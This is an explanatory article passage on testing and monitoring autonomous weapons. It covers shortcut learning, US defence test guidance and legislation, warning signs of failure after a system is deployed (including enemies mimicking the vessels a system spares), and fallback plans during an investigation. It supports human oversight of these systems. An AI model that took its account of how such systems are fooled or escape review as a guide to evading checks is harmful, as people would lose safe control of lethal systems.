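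A system that does well on all four measures is probably better than one that fails any of them, but it could still get the right answers for bad reasons. For example, it might spare a hospital only because every hospital in its training pictures had a car park. Buchan similarly says that when software's makers can't explain its success, that success may be "more luck than judgement". Testers can look for such shortcuts by removing the car park from the hospital pictures or adding one to a picture of a barracks, but they will not think of every shortcut.

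### What armed forces have published

Most of the recent public guidance is American. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. That is broadly fair, since the directive requires rigorous and realistic tests without describing them in detail, but the department has published more detail elsewhere. Its December 2024 manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, provides procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. Two of the department's 2025 guidebooks cover testing during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* tells testers to examine unexpected behaviour and whether operators trust a system too much or too little. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*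 covers the difficulties that arise when designers remove the human operator or greatly reduce the operator's role.

President Trump's June memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, according to the White House. It requires publication of these methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. It also calls for plans for a national security AI test range. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons.

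None of this shows that a particular weapon is safe. To judge its safety, outsiders would need to see its test results, including the number of trials, the mix of scenarios and the mistakes.

### Watching the system after deployment

The American directive requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Richard and colleagues also propose setting conditions under which old test evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible even for a narrow system whose software never changes, because the enemy and the shipping around it will change.

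Suppose the tests indicated no more than one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters, and the navy discovers two in the first 1,000. If the tests were right, there would be less than a 0.5% chance of this happening, so something is almost certainly wrong. But by then the system may have sunk two civilian ships. The navy should suspend automatic firing after the first, and should look for earlier signs of failure:

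- The system flags 10% of ships as hostile in waters where it flagged 4% during trials, and nothing else suggests that more warships have arrived.
- Radar and cameras disagree about the same ship more often than before.
- Operators start overriding the system much more often, or stop overriding it altogether.
- The system nearly fires at friendly aircraft or civilian ships, and somebody stops it just in time.
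- Hospitals and independent investigators repeatedly count more casualties than the system predicted.
- Enemy ships begin to copy the speed, route or markings of vessels that the system spares.
- Crews use the system in weather, traffic or places that the tests did not cover.
- Records of what the sensors showed are missing, or nobody knows which software version a ship is running.

Most of these could have an innocent explanation. The share of ships flagged as hostile may rise because an enemy fleet has arrived, and operators may stop overriding the system because it has improved. Investigators can check whether that is the case by reviewing a random sample of the system's decisions, including those where it held fire. If they look only at the ships it attacked, they will miss the warships it let through.

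The navy also needs a plan for the period while it investigates. It can keep a suspect anti-ship missile in its launcher for a week, but switching off the interceptors could leave the city undefended. It might restore the last software version that passed its tests, close the airspace to airliners, or require an officer to approve each launch. Crews need to have practised these measures before the next attack.
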